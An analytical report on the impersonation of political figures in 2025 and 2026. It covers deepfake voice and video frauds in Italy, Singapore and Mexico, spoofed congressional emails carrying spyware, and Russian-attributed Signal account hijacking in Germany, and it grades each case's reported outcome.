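In July 2025, American trade groups, law firms and government agencies received an email that appeared to come from Representative John Moolenaar, a harsh critic of Beijing, asking for comments on draft legislation. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* (2025) reported that the attachment contained spyware and that the recipients also included think tanks and at least one foreign government. The timing and the choice of recipients suggest that the attack was aimed at trade talks that American and Chinese officials were about to hold in Sweden, since the recipients included the kinds of organisations that advise American negotiators or hear from them.

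Trade associations are so often asked to comment on bills that the request itself would have raised no suspicion. The sender's non-government address was a better clue, but congressional staff sometimes use personal accounts for work, so a busy lawyer might have let it pass. The committee described the recipients as "trusted counterparts" in a statement summarised in MLex's *China-linked hackers target US trade negotiations, House members say* (2025). If they were, the hackers had learned whom Moolenaar's office dealt with, as the people behind the Cardin call had learned about Cardin's friendship with Kuleba.

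Analysts traced the spyware to APT41, a hacking group believed to work for Chinese intelligence, according to Reuters' *US investigating malware email targeting trade talks with China*. APT41 is a different group from APT31, which sent the tracking emails to officials' spouses in 2018. Investigators can compare spyware's code and servers with those used in earlier attacks, which may be why this case was publicly attributed and the Wiles and Rubio cases weren't. The committee also blamed China. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, accused the committee's members of using "unscrupulous means to attack and smear China", Insurance Journal (2025) reported.

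Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, backed Moolenaar but was careful about the attribution. In a letter to the FBI and the director of national intelligence, Krishnamoorthi (2025) cited news reports for the attribution and asked what else the group had done, "to the extent" that it was responsible. He also asked whether this kind of impersonation had led to a breach at any American organisation. He requested the answers in a classified briefing, so the government may know of breaches that it hasn't made public.

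On the public evidence, the emails got no further than stage one. The Journal reported what the spyware would have let the hackers do if a recipient had opened the attachment, but nobody has said publicly that anyone opened it. Government agencies were among the recipients, but no report identifies an official with authority over the talks who read the message, so it would be a guess to say that the emails reached stage four.

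Krishnamoorthi pointed out that the false emails would do harm even if nobody opened the file, because people who had read about them would be more sceptical of real emails from the committee. That is a problem for a committee that relies on outsiders for information about China.

According to Moolenaar, quoted in Jones (2025), hackers also targeted the committee's own staff in January 2025. They tried to get information from four staff members who were working on a confidential investigation into ZPMC, a Chinese state-owned crane maker. Moolenaar called this campaign similar to the one that used his name to approach people outside Congress, but he did not say that the same group ran both.

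### What the FBI added between May and December

The FBI's two warnings share much of their wording and almost all of their protective advice, but the threat had broadened by the time of the second.

| | May 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity since | April 2025 | At least 2023 |
| Identities used | Senior US officials | Senior state, White House and cabinet officials, and members of Congress |
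| Targets | Many current or former senior officials, and their contacts | Individuals, including officials' relatives and personal acquaintances |
| Subjects and offers | None listed | Trade and security policy, relations between countries, a meeting with the president, a seat on a company's board |
| What the impostors sought | Access to personal accounts | A code that exposes the target's contact list, identity documents, money sent abroad, introductions |

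In May, the FBI described a fairly narrow scheme in which an impostor built rapport with a target, proposed moving to another messaging platform and sent a malicious link that supposedly led there. The impostor could then also pose as people in the target's stolen contacts to get information or money.

By December, the FBI was describing impostors who didn't need to send a link. They opened with a subject the target knew well and almost immediately asked to move to an encrypted app. There they might offer a meeting with Trump or say that a company was considering the target for its board. Both offers would appeal more to a donor or an executive than to a cabinet secretary, who can already meet with the president. Requests for introductions would also help impostors who start with acquaintances reach someone more important.

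The FBI didn't explain why it had moved the start of the activity back by more than a year. Agents may have found older cases by the same people, or they may have grouped together unrelated impostors who used the same method. Either way, the Trump administration's relaxed use of phones and messaging apps can't account for the earlier messages, which were sent when Joe Biden was president, though it may have made impersonation easier in 2025.

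Neither warning helps much in judging how often the method worked. The FBI did not say how many people were targeted or how much money and how many accounts were lost, and it did not estimate how many messages used a synthetic voice. In December it called the targets "victims" even when describing only what impostors had asked them to do. If the impostors got no further than making requests, the campaign reached stage two. It probably reached stage three, since it ran for over two years, but the FBI didn't confirm any particular loss.

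### Why 32,424 complaints say little about this threat

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 32,424 complaints about government impersonation in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That was up from 17,367 in 2024, and reported losses rose from $406 million to $798 million, MeriTalk (2026) reported. Complaints had risen more slowly the year before, from about 14,200 in 2023, according to FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025* (2026).

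Complaints rose 87% in a year. The average loss per complaint rose only from about $23,400 to about $24,600, so total losses grew mainly because there were more complaints.

The category depends on whom the criminal impersonates, and the target can be anyone. According to FEDagent, many of the scams started in overseas call centres, and some callers pressed people for money. In 2026, the FBI described impostors who posed as its agents and contacted people who had already reported a fraud, to cheat them again. It also warned of AI-generated videos in which a senior FBI leader appeared to direct viewers to a copy of the bureau's complaint site. Such scams can reach thousands of people who have never met an official.

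Scams that impersonate federal agencies work differently from the impersonation of a particular official. Government Executive's *Scammers posing as federal officials drive complaints up* (2026) attributed the scams' success to the authority and urgency that people associate with institutions. A caller who claims to be from the tax office only has to sound official, because the person who answers doesn't know anyone there. Whoever impersonated Wiles had to sound like her to people who knew her, and failed with some of them.

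Complaints rose by 15,057 in 2025, and impostors who pose as senior officials to get into personal accounts probably explain little of that increase. If all five known targets of the false Rubio had filed a complaint, they would have made up 0.03% of the rise. Complaints from 300 officials, aides and relatives would have made up only 2%. A reader of MeriTalk could easily take the increase as a measure of the impersonation campaign, because MeriTalk described the impostors right after giving the totals.

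The total probably also misses some relevant cases. A foreign minister has little reason to file an American crime complaint, and the FBI tells victims of the campaign to contact their own security officials as well as IC3. A report about a malicious link may fall under phishing and spoofing, which had 191,561 complaints in 2025. Impersonation aimed at decision-makers could have doubled or halved that year without visibly changing the government-impersonation figure.

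### Were these ordinary scams with famous names?

Krebs on Security wrote that the Wiles impostor seemed to be after money and was "not particularly sophisticated". Tom Warrick, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, told Bloomberg Government that the affair was "a really serious problem". They could both be right, since even an unsophisticated thief with the private numbers of senators and governors is a problem. But if the cases of 2025 were just fraud, they provide little evidence about attempts to influence public decisions.

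There is a strong case that the person impersonating Wiles was a fraudster rather than a spy. A spy who had convinced a senator that the texts came from the chief of staff would be foolish to ask for cash, because few requests are more likely to end the conversation. FBI officials had also played down foreign involvement. The request for names of possible pardon recipients is harder to explain as fraud, but a fraudster could use the names to find people who would pay for a promise of clemency.

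In its December warning, the FBI listed questions about trade and security negotiations among the impostors' ways of keeping a target engaged, along with offers of meetings and board seats. It listed money, codes, documents and introductions separately, as things the impostors requested. The questions could be a spy's attempt to gather information, but a fraudster might also ask a trade expert about tariffs simply to sound like a real official. Telling the two apart would require a record of what the impostor did next.

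Fraud explains the Rubio case less well. Foreign ministers are unlikely targets for a wire transfer request, but access to their accounts would be valuable to an intelligence service. Hoaxers have also targeted foreign ministers for years. The New York Times recalled that Boris Johnson spent 18 minutes on the phone in 2018 with someone claiming to be the prime minister of Armenia. In 2024, David Cameron had a video call and exchanged texts with someone posing as Petro Poroshenko, the former president of Ukraine. Audio of Johnson's call later came out, as one would expect if the hoaxer wanted an audience. Nothing similar seems to have come out from the Rubio impersonator, but this is only weak evidence against a hoax, because a hoaxer who got no replies would have had nothing worth releasing.

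The objection that this was petty fraud fails in the Moolenaar case if the attribution to APT41 is right. Even without that attribution, sending spyware to trade lawyers and government agencies just before a negotiation looks much more like spying.

The cases of 2025 therefore probably had different culprits with different aims, and the campaign the FBI described may itself have had more than one culprit. Capture would require lasting influence over a decision-maker, and none of the cases shows that or even an attempt at it. The Moolenaar emails come closest to affecting policy. Their apparent purpose was to learn the American position in the talks, which could have helped China bargain without deceiving any negotiator.

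By early December 2026, no arrests appeared to have been announced in the Wiles case or the wider campaign reported by the FBI, and nobody had publicly identified the person who impersonated Rubio. It remained unclear who had texted Andy Burnham that summer while posing as Wiles. British officials had worried that her phone was compromised, according to Mediaite's *UK Prime Minister Duped Into Messaging Someone Pretending to be Susie Wiles*. Their embassy in Washington alerted the White House, which denied that the incident was connected to a hack of her devices.

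Investigators have had more success with corporate fraud. In November 2026, authorities accused three men of using deepfakes to take $129 million from businesses (Kapko, 2026, *Authorities accuse trio of using AI deepfakes to defraud $129M from businesses*). The men allegedly posed as chief executives and lawyers to get accounting staff to send large wire transfers. Those payments passed through banks, which keep records, so investigators had much more to trace than when an impostor only asks a senator for names.

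## Cloned politicians' voices used on donors, business figures and officials, 2025 and 2026

Bank records also helped Italian investigators in February 2025, after callers imitating the defence minister took almost a million euros from a Milan oil businessman. That fraud resembles two that came to light in 2026, in Singapore and Mexico. In each, someone posing as an aide or secretary made the first contact, and the supposed politician appeared only once the target was expecting it. An aide is easy to impersonate because few people outside government know what a minister's secretary sounds like. A call from an aide also makes the politician's appearance more believable, since real ministers have staff who arrange their calls.

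### A ransom for journalists nobody had kidnapped

The Italian calls seemed to come from government offices in Rome. According to tech360.tv, which drew on Reuters, callers posing as defence ministry officials passed the phone to someone claiming to be the minister, Guido Crosetto. LaPresse (2025) reported that someone posing as a general also took part. The supposed minister asked for money to free journalists held in the Middle East and said the government could not be directly involved.

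In the invented hostage story, that last detail explained why a minister would need a private citizen's money, why the money had to go abroad and why there would be no official paperwork. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent two transfers of just over €470,000 each to a Dutch account, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*. He expected to get the money back, according to Geo News' *Scammer defrauds Italian businessman of €1m using AI voice*.

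The fraud surfaced within days because several targets reported it to Milan prosecutors. By February 10, Moratti and the families that own a pharmaceutical group, the gunmaker Beretta and the supermarket chain Esselunga had filed criminal complaints, according to ANSA's *Esselunga join Moratti, Minervini, Beretta in Crosetto case* (2025). Prosecutors said the callers had also targeted the fashion designer Giorgio Armani and Patrizio Bertelli, co-founder of Prada. tech360.tv listed both men among those "deceived", but Geo News said only that they were targets. Moratti appears to have been the only one who paid.

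One payment from six known targets isn't a reliable success rate, because the list leaves out anyone who hung up and forgot about the call and anyone who paid but was too embarrassed to complain. Such a fraud can still be worth attempting, since a single success brought in about €940,000.

On February 12 prosecutors announced that they had found nearly all of the money in the Dutch account and blocked it, although officials had expected it to be hard to retrieve. The freeze stopped the thieves from spending the money but did not return it to its owner, although some reports called it "recovered". ANSA (2025) reported that the investigation then turned to two Dutch nationals, one with a criminal record for serious offences. The callers had allegedly asked Moratti for another million euros, so they may have thought that he still believed them.

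Crosetto said that the callers had used AI to copy his voice. He probably could not have known this unless investigators told him, and a good mimic might have been convincing enough over the phone. Either way, the fraud reached stage three on the outcome scale because the callers obtained money. They did not deceive the minister himself, and nobody is known to have asked him for anything.

### A false summit in Singapore

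In May 2026, Singapore's police disclosed that a businessman had lost at least S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million) after a Zoom call with a fake version of the prime minister, Lawrence Wong. Malay Mail (2026) reported that someone posing as Wong Hong Kuan, the Secretary to the Cabinet, sent the invitation by WhatsApp, and that an email from a fraudulent address followed. The fraudsters asked him to sign a confidentiality agreement and showed him forged documents, according to Shin Min Daily News' *Scammers impersonate Prime Minister’s Secretary using deepfake technology* (2026).

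The meeting was supposedly about funding connected with the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz. Beltran (2026), in *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?*, lists President Tharman Shanmugaratnam, the cabinet minister Indranee Rajah and foreign dignitaries among the others impersonated. VegOut's *Inside the deepfake Zoom “boardroom” that cost a Singapore businessman S$4.9 million* adds Canada's foreign minister and officials from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank. VegOut is a lifestyle site, so those additions deserve some caution.

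The fake Wong ended the meeting by thanking the businessman for attending. Someone posing as a lawyer then followed up about the payment. The businessman believed he was providing "urgent funding", according to Mothership's *Fake Zoom call with PM Wong* (2026).

Police obtained footage of the call, so the synthetic impersonation is better documented here than in the other two cases. In findings that Caproasia reproduced, they noted that the speech didn't match the speakers' lips, the background was distorted and all the sound came from one account instead of from the separate participants. They concluded that the fraudsters had broadcast pre-recorded video with false audio laid over it.

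The fraudsters therefore didn't need a system that could answer the target in real time, as long as he didn't ask the prime minister a difficult question. A formal meeting full of dignitaries made that less likely, because a guest who has never attended one will probably wait to be invited to speak. Senator Cardin, by contrast, conversed with the false Kuleba, who gave himself away by asking pointed questions. In Singapore, only the false cabinet secretary and the false lawyer may have had to improvise, and neither had a famous face.

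This fraud also stopped at stage three. The businessman was the only person known to have lost money on that call, and the officials whose faces appeared on it took no part. He was probably not the only target, since police had earlier issued an advisory about a growing number of such cases, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore police obtain deepfake footage used in S$4.9 million government impersonation scam* (2026).

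### Who was extorted in Mexico, and in whose voice

On October 8, 2026, Mexican authorities announced the arrest of a former state treasurer, his wife, two of their children and a bodyguard. An AFP summary in Jamaica Observer's *Mexico busts extortion network that used AI to clone VIP voices* (2026) described the charge as extorting judges, governors and presidency employees with clones of their own voices, though a governor would be unlikely to believe a call from someone using his own voice.

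According to *Se hacían pasar por ministros y gobernadores con ayuda de IA* (2026), from the Mexican outlet Eje Central, the group allegedly posed as Supreme Court justices, governors, mayors and other officials. The alleged victims were politicians, public servants and business people. Some officials may therefore have been victims, but the judges and governors in the AFP summary were mainly people the group impersonated.

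Grande (2026), in *Luis Miranda usaba IA para suplantar a Olga Sánchez Cordero y extorsionar*, names four of them:

- Olga Sánchez Cordero, a retired Supreme Court justice
- Lázaro Cárdenas Batel, head of the president's office
- Horacio Duarte, secretary general of the State of Mexico's government
- Ariadna Montiel, national president of the ruling party, Morena

Cárdenas Batel's job is much like Susie Wiles's in Washington, and an impostor could exploit it in the same way. Grande links the use of AI specifically to Sánchez Cordero and lists the other three as people whose identities the group used. The authorities allege that the group cloned officials' voices, but it is not clear that it cloned all four people's voices.

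Diario Amanecer's *Caen cinco por presunta red de extorsión que usaba IA* (2026) reported that members of the group allegedly first posed as private secretaries, the aides who manage a Mexican official's calls and diary, to win trust and collect personal and professional information. Someone posing as the official then allegedly called or wrote to the target. The group could also allegedly generate conversations between several false officials and share them with a target. In Ashraf's scheme of trust signals, this would count as the apparent agreement of other people, which is harder to fake with a single cloned voice.

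The former treasurer, whom Aristegui Noticias' *Cómo un exfuncionario estatal de Michoacán montó con IA una sofisticada red* (2026) named as Luis Miranda Contreras, had run the finances of the state of Michoacán in 2012 and 2013. Investigators say his career gave him phone numbers and a close knowledge of how governments work. Rangel's *Cae en Edomex familia que clonaba voces con IA* (2026) reports that he also used expressions common among officials. The impersonators of Kuleba and Wiles gave themselves away by behaving unlike the people they imitated. If the allegations are right, an insider's knowledge solved much of that problem for the Mexican group, which needed software only for the voice. The group had allegedly been active since at least 2021, so it may have started without cloning voices.

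A judge ruled on October 6 that the extortion case against all five could proceed and ordered them held in custody. The ruling is not a conviction. Investigators seized phones, SIM cards and luxury vehicles, and matched some of the phones and cards to numbers connected with victims. The matches support the claim that the calls and messages came from the group, but they don't show that any of the voices were synthetic. The number of victims and their losses were still under investigation, according to Quadratín México's *Suplantan identidad de Cárdenas Batel, Olga Sánchez y Horacio Duarte* (2026).

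This case differs from those in Italy and Singapore in what the group allegedly wanted. Besides cash for supposed political operations, the impostors asked targets to speed up payments, give people jobs and contract services. If a public servant hired someone because a false governor asked, the impersonation changed an official decision, which is stage five. A job can last for years, so such a hire would have a longer effect than a single payment.

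But in the one attempt that Diario Amanecer describes in detail, the group allegedly offered a government contract to a company that makes technology for secure identity documents, and wanted a large amount of cash in return. That is fraud against a business, using the promise of a public decision. No named official is known to have granted a job or contract at the group's request. The allegations therefore support stage three for the money and stage four for any official who dealt with an impostor, but stage five is only a possibility.

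### Candidates' voices in the American midterms

In October 2026, the FBI warned that fraudsters could use the midterm elections to target people much less prominent than Moratti (alert PSA261015-3). They could collect donations fraudulently, sell merchandise that never arrives and steal voters' personal details. The FBI said they might impersonate a candidate, a campaign, a government body or someone the victim trusts, and listed AI-generated voices, images and messages among their tools.

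Several of these frauds predate the October 2026 alert, which updated one from 2024. In the earlier alert, the FBI (2024) described a false investment pool and people who falsely claim to represent a real political action committee, an organisation that raises and spends money on elections, and then keep the contributions. The 2026 version of the investment scheme promises donors a guaranteed return if their candidate wins and a larger share for recruiting others. A campaign donation can't earn a return, so anyone who knows how donations work should recognise the offer as fraud, even if the caller sounds exactly like the candidate.

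According to the headline on Markovic's article, scammers were cloning candidates' voices, but the FBI said only that scammers "could exploit" the election. Markovic names no candidate and gives no total for losses. The alert is good evidence that the FBI considered the method a threat, but it includes no specific case to grade. If a donor did pay, the fraud would reach stage three.

### Why people comply

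The stories that impostors chose are the best guide to what they thought would persuade people. Victims' explanations would be better evidence of what persuaded them, but people who have just lost a large sum do not always know why they believed the impostor.

| Case | Request | Main appeals | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 2025 | Ransom money | Patriotism, rank, secrecy | 3 |
| Singapore, 2026 | Emergency funding | Access, rank, secrecy | 3 |
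| Mexico, 2021 to 2026 (alleged) | Cash, jobs, contracts | Rank, favours, sometimes fear | 3 for the money, 4 if officials dealt with impostors |
| US midterms, 2026 (a warning) | Donations, personal data | Support for a candidate, profit | No case to grade |

The caller's supposed rank matters in all three frauds, but it affects targets differently. Most people would be astonished to get a call from the defence minister, but a man who has owned Inter Milan would be less surprised, because ministers do call people like him. Wealth makes these targets worth robbing and also makes the call plausible. A Mexican mayor or civil servant may depend on a more senior official for a budget or a career, so refusing could be risky even if nobody makes a threat.

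Access was probably the strongest attraction in Singapore. The businessman was invited into a private meeting with the head of government and foreign dignitaries before anyone asked him for money. Kalla and Broockman's experiment with congressional offices suggests that real access is valuable. People who value it have a reason not to offend anyone who seems to offer it.

An appeal to patriotism can make hesitation seem harmful, when in an investment decision it would seem careful. A businessman asked to pay a ransom may fear that hostages will die if he delays. The Singapore story also involved a national emergency, but it is harder to tell whether the victim thought he was helping his country or joining an exclusive group.

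Secrecy helped the fraudsters most, because it discouraged the one check that would have exposed them. Moratti could have called Crosetto's real office, but the story implied that the ministry would have to deny everything. In Singapore, the confidentiality agreement gave the victim a reason not to consult a colleague or his own lawyer. Genuine government requests can also be confidential, so secrecy alone doesn't prove fraud, but there is no reason to keep a request secret from the official who is supposedly making it.

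Only the Mexican case clearly involved fear. According to Aristegui Noticias, the group made threats in some cases. Fear may also have kept some victims silent afterwards, because a business owner who had paid cash for a public contract could not easily report the loss without admitting to an attempted bribe.

### Whether anyone used a donor to reach an official

No public evidence from these cases shows an impostor using a donor or business figure to influence an official. In Italy and Singapore, the impostors defrauded rich people, and the American warning is about defrauding donors of smaller sums. Nothing suggests that the fraudsters chose Moratti or the Singapore businessman because either man had given money to a politician, so "donor" describes them only loosely.

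Stealing from a donor and using the donor to influence a politician require opposite behaviour from the victim. A thief posing as Crosetto needs Moratti not to contact the real Crosetto, because a single conversation between them would end the fraud. Someone who wanted to influence Crosetto through Moratti would need the two to talk, and would have to pose as someone else. The cover stories in the Italian and Singaporean cases depended on secrecy, which would have defeated an influence operation.

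The danger is still plausible. If congressional offices give real donors more meetings, a donor who believes a false story could probably get a meeting and would tell the story more convincingly than an impostor. The closest known step in that direction is the Washington impostors' requests for introductions, which could lead to officials but also to other wealthy people.

The absence of a known case is only limited evidence that none has occurred. Moratti noticed that a million euros was missing, and his complaint helped start an investigation. A donor who unknowingly passed a false claim to a minister would have lost no money, and might never discover the deception and report it.

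## Hijacked messaging and email accounts, 2026

When an attacker secretly reads someone's messages, the victim also loses no money and may never find out. On February 6, 2026, Germany's domestic intelligence service (the BfV) and its cybersecurity office (the BSI) warned that attackers were getting into messaging accounts, mainly on Signal. The targets were senior politicians, military officers, diplomats and investigative journalists in Germany and elsewhere in Europe. According to the BfV and BSI's *Phishing über Messengerdienste* (2026), the attackers posed as Signal's support staff, or used another pretext, and talked people into giving them access, without using malware or exploiting any flaw in the apps. By the end of April, the German press had named the president of the Bundestag (the federal parliament) and two cabinet ministers among the victims.

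### What a real account offers that a cloned voice doesn't

Some people contacted by someone impersonating Susie Wiles noticed that the calls didn't come from her number. An attacker using her real account would have avoided that problem, because the messages would have appeared under her name in recipients' saved contacts.

Old messages also help an attacker decide what to write, and the contact list shows whom to approach next. With access to a few weeks of her messages, Wiles's impostor might not have asked the questions about Trump that made lawmakers suspicious.

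Group chats may give attackers the biggest advantage, because an attacker who deceives one member can read what all the others write. If the attempts are independent, an attacker with a 2% chance of deceiving each member of a fifty-person group has about a 64% chance of deceiving at least one. An attacker who wants information then only has to read the chat, without getting anyone to believe or act on a message.

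Friends can still expose a hijacked account by phoning its owner, but they have no reason to call if the attacker never sends a message. The German and American warnings about hijacked accounts describe no use of voice cloning, and none of the methods in them requires it.

### Four ways into an account

| Method | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can send | Whether the victim notices | What ends the access |
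|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden linked device | Contacts, new messages and the last 45 days of old ones | Messages in the victim's name | Usually not at first | Removing the device in the app's settings |
| Full takeover | Contacts and new messages, but none from before the attack | Messages in the victim's name | Yes, because the victim loses the account | Deleting the account, if the victim still can |
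| Stolen backup recovery key | Backed-up private and group messages | Messages in the victim's name, after also taking over the account | Perhaps only if a takeover follows | A new key blocks later backup downloads, but copies already taken remain |
| Consent phishing | Emails and files covered by the permission | Emails in the victim's name | Often not | Revoking the application's permission |

Signal and WhatsApp let people use one account on several devices. In the linked-device attack, the victim scans a code or follows a link that adds the attacker's device to the account. The victim's own phone keeps working, so the main clue is an unfamiliar entry in the list of linked devices. An IT department can't easily check for this. The government of Thuringia wrote in an answer to a state legislator that only the user can detect this kind of compromise (Thüringer Landtag, *Mögliche Betroffenheit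 von Thüringer Landesbehörden und Verfassungsorganen durch aktuelle Phishing-Angriffe*, 2026).

In a full takeover, the victim gives the attacker a verification code, a PIN or both, which the attacker uses to register the account on another phone. The victim would normally notice losing the account, but the false support staff sometimes explain the loss away by telling them to register a new one. Contacts may see a notice that the victim's phone number or safety number (a code for checking who is at the other end of a chat) has changed, but many will probably assume the victim has bought a new phone.

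The German authorities had trouble explaining how to end a full account takeover. On May 6, BfV president Sinan Selen wrote to members of parliament and their staff that only Signal could delete the old account (Selen, 2026, in *Sensibilisierung bezüglich andauernder Phishing-Angriffe über Messenger-Dienste wie Signal*). Two days later, the BfV updated its guide, *Phishing via Messenger-Dienste insbesondere Signal* (2026), to say that Signal couldn't delete it either. Earlier advice had told people who were locked out to change their PIN, but heise online's *Signal phishing warning* pointed out that this could not work.

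Under the May 8 guide, victims have to warn their contacts through another channel, and the contacts have to block the old account and get it removed from every group. But an attacker who has a group's invitation link can rejoin from a new account, so the guide suggests deleting the group and starting a new one with people whose identities have been checked another way.

A full takeover doesn't give the attacker older messages, but a backup recovery key can, because it unlocks a saved copy of the user's messages. In June, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that attackers posing as support staff had begun asking for this key. According to the agencies' *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026), a stolen key still works if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number. The victim can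 therefore lose the new account too.

In consent phishing, which the State Department warned about in 2025, the victim signs in on a real Microsoft or Google page and then approves a malicious application. Checking the page's address, which could have alerted John Podesta's staff to the fake Google page in 2016, doesn't help because the page is real. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Gain Access to Victim Accounts Through Consent Phishing* (2026) warns that changing the password doesn't help either, so a victim who changes it may wrongly think the problem is over.

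### The campaign in Germany

*Signal will in Zukunft stärker vor Phishing warnen* (Reuter, 2026) says that the news site netzpolitik.org reported on January 28, nine days before the official warning, that the attackers were targeting many journalists. The authorities later told parliamentary committees that they had learned of the attacks in January. Reuter reports that a member of parliament whom the attackers had reached in late 2025 might have told both agencies sooner.

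In January, researchers at Amnesty International found more than 13,700 phone numbers of potential victims in the attackers' database. AP's *Germany suspects Russia is behind Signal phishing that targeted top officials* (2026) reports that in late April the magazine Der Spiegel, citing government sources, put the number of compromised accounts in German politics at about 300. These figures can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the database may have included people in other countries and the 300 were only the victims in German politics identified by April.

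Arndt Freytag von Loringhoven, a former vice president of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, is one of the few victims who have spoken publicly. After the attackers took over his account, some of his contacts received what looked like an invitation to a WhatsApp channel, with a link to another phishing site. Bernhard (2026), in *Signal Phishing Attack*, traced the attack from that link for the investigative newsroom CORRECTIV. The case is the clearest public example in this campaign of attackers using a trusted person's real account against the people who trust him. The takeover of his account puts the attack at stage three on the outcome scale (access obtained). For his contacts, the public evidence supports only stage one, because none of them has said publicly that the link worked.

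By speaking up, he may have protected others. Falk Steiner, a journalist who analysed the campaign for the technology site heise online, praised him for putting the warning ahead of his embarrassment (Steiner, in *Signal attacks*). Other people learned of a hijacked account only when it disappeared from a group chat or someone told them in person.

In his letter of May 6, Selen wrote that the campaign was spreading "exponentially" and that the attackers had changed their opening messages as soon as the old ones became public. Exponential growth is possible because each hijacked account gives the attackers new people to approach. But Selen gave no figures, and the campaign may have spread more slowly than the word implies.

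### The party chat that included Chancellor Merz

On April 22, Der Spiegel reported that attackers had compromised the Signal account of Julia Klöckner, the president of the Bundestag. She also sits on the executive committee of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), the party of Chancellor Friedrich Merz. According to the report, as summarised in the AFP story *German parliament speaker targeted in phishing attack* (Arab News, 2026), the committee's members, including Merz, communicate in a Signal group. Klöckner's spokesman would neither confirm nor deny the compromise.

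The chat could matter more than Klöckner's private messages. A party's leaders may include ministers, state premiers and the heads of its parliamentary group, and they can use the chat to work out a position before the cabinet or parliament discusses it. An attacker who read it could learn what a governing party was willing to concede and who in the party disagreed.

No public evidence shows that the attackers read the group chat. The Insider's *Hackers breach Bundestag president Julia Klöckner's account on Signal, Der Spiegel reports* notes that it remained unclear whether they had reached the chat or what they had obtained. The BfV warned the Bundestag in writing that attackers were probably reading many parliamentary Signal groups almost unnoticed, but it didn't identify this group.

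Der Spiegel also reported that an examination of Merz's phone had found nothing irregular. That is reassuring about his own account but reveals little about the chat, because an attacker in Klöckner's account would see everything she could, including Merz's messages to the group. The attackers had also tried and failed to get into Merz's account, according to Der Spiegel's reporting as relayed by Seythal, who covered the case for Reuters.

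Public accounts of Klöckner's case don't establish which method worked on her. A hidden linked device could have given the attackers 45 days of old messages as well as new ones, while a full takeover would have given them only new messages, and other members of the group might have noticed the change.

Within days, Der Spiegel reported that the attackers had allegedly compromised the accounts of Education Minister Karin Prien and Building Minister Verena Hubertz. A spokesperson for Prien said that her ministry could not discuss how the government communicates, according to osna.fm's *Cabinet Ministers and Bundestag President Hit by Signal Phishing Attack*. AP found no official confirmation of any victim's name, but the Social Democrats and the Left said that the attacks had caught "a few" of their members of parliament, according to AFP's *Germany launches spying probe into Signal attacks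 targeting MPs* (2026).

A government spokesperson told reporters that the government, the chancellor and his ministers communicate over secure channels. That can be true even if the attackers read the leadership chat, because the chat belongs to a party. Steiner explains in *No hack, just ignorance*, a commentary on the affair, that German parties may not use the state's equipment for party business, so their leaders usually talk on private phones. Merz is the chancellor, a party leader, a member of parliament and a board member of his local party association, and each role has different rules.

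If Der Spiegel's reporting is right, the campaign reached stage three in the accounts of Klöckner and both ministers. It also reached stage four, because the attackers sent false messages to people with public authority. But those messages were about account security, so they weren't an attempt to influence policy. No one has published evidence that the attackers used these accounts to send a false message to another official, or that anyone changed a decision as a result.

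On April 27, an unnamed official in Berlin said that the authorities had notified the affected people and stopped the leak from their devices, but could not rule out further victims, according to Bloomberg's *Germany Suspects Russia Behind Cyberattack on Top Officials* (2026). Nine days later, Selen warned that the campaign was still spreading, so the leak had stopped only for the victims the authorities had found.

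### Thousands of accounts, and the evidence against Russia

The German victims were part of a wider campaign. On March 20, the FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026) reported that attackers had gained access to thousands of messaging accounts around the world. The targets included current and former American officials, military personnel, political figures and journalists. The two agencies blamed hackers associated with Russian intelligence and stressed that the attackers had not broken the apps' encryption. The FBI's diagram of the linked-device attack shows the attackers first posing as one of the victim's contacts.

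Access to thousands of accounts is clearly stage three. It is a much better measure of success than anything in the FBI's 2025 warnings about people impersonating officials, which included no count of compromised accounts. But the agencies didn't report what the attackers did with the accounts or how many belonged to decision-makers.

The June update identified the culprits more specifically as officers of Russia's FSB embedded with its border guards, and others working for the Russian military services. Security researchers track the groups involved as UNC5792 and UNC4221. On June 29 the US State Department offered $10 million for information about their members, according to CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (June 2026)* (2026), a digest from the European Union institutions' cybersecurity service.

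The FBI also announced in late June that it had seized 26 web addresses connected with the attacks. At least six showed signs of Defisher, a phishing tool advertised in Russian hacker forums, according to *Nach CORRECTIV-Recherche* (Bernhard, 2026).

CORRECTIV had found Defisher in March on servers of Aeza, a Russian company that had earlier hosted Russian state propaganda operations. Amnesty found a second tool, also programmed in Russian. These discoveries make a Russian origin likely, but anyone in those forums could have bought Defisher for just under $700, and Bernhard found no direct evidence of the Russian state's involvement.

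The case against the Russian state itself depends more on the choice of targets and on unpublished government intelligence. Dutch intelligence had also blamed Russian state hackers in early March, but allied services share information, so the Dutch and American findings may not be independent. By late April the German government suspected Russia but had not formally accused it, and Russia denies such spying. The German espionage investigation was still open in September. AP reported that the investigation began in mid-February, while Seythal reported mid-April.

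It is unclear whether AI played any part. In November, the German government said it could not prove direct use of generative AI in security incidents at federal bodies, though it assumed attackers already used AI to support their work (Deutscher Bundestag's *KI-Einsatz bei Cyberangriffen nur eingeschränkt nachweisbar* (2026)). A language model could have improved the wording of a fake support message, but the attackers could send the same text to thousands of people, so they only had to write it well once.

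### The FBI's September warning names no culprit

On September 1 the FBI described another campaign, which had begun in late 2025. The attackers used consent phishing against the personal accounts of prominent people, their relatives and their acquaintances. They posed on a messaging app as government officials, journalists or other public figures and sent a link that supposedly led to a shared file. In earlier versions, they posed as event organisers who needed to verify a guest's identity.

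The FBI didn't link this campaign to Russian intelligence, although both campaigns began with messages from impostors and security companies had linked the consent phishing of 2025 to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Kapko (2026), in *FBI raises alarm over deceptive phishing campaign targeting prominent people*, noted that officials didn't describe the attackers' origin or aims, or give details about the victims or their number. Criminals could also be responsible, since they too can register a malicious application and may be able to make money from a prominent person's inbox.

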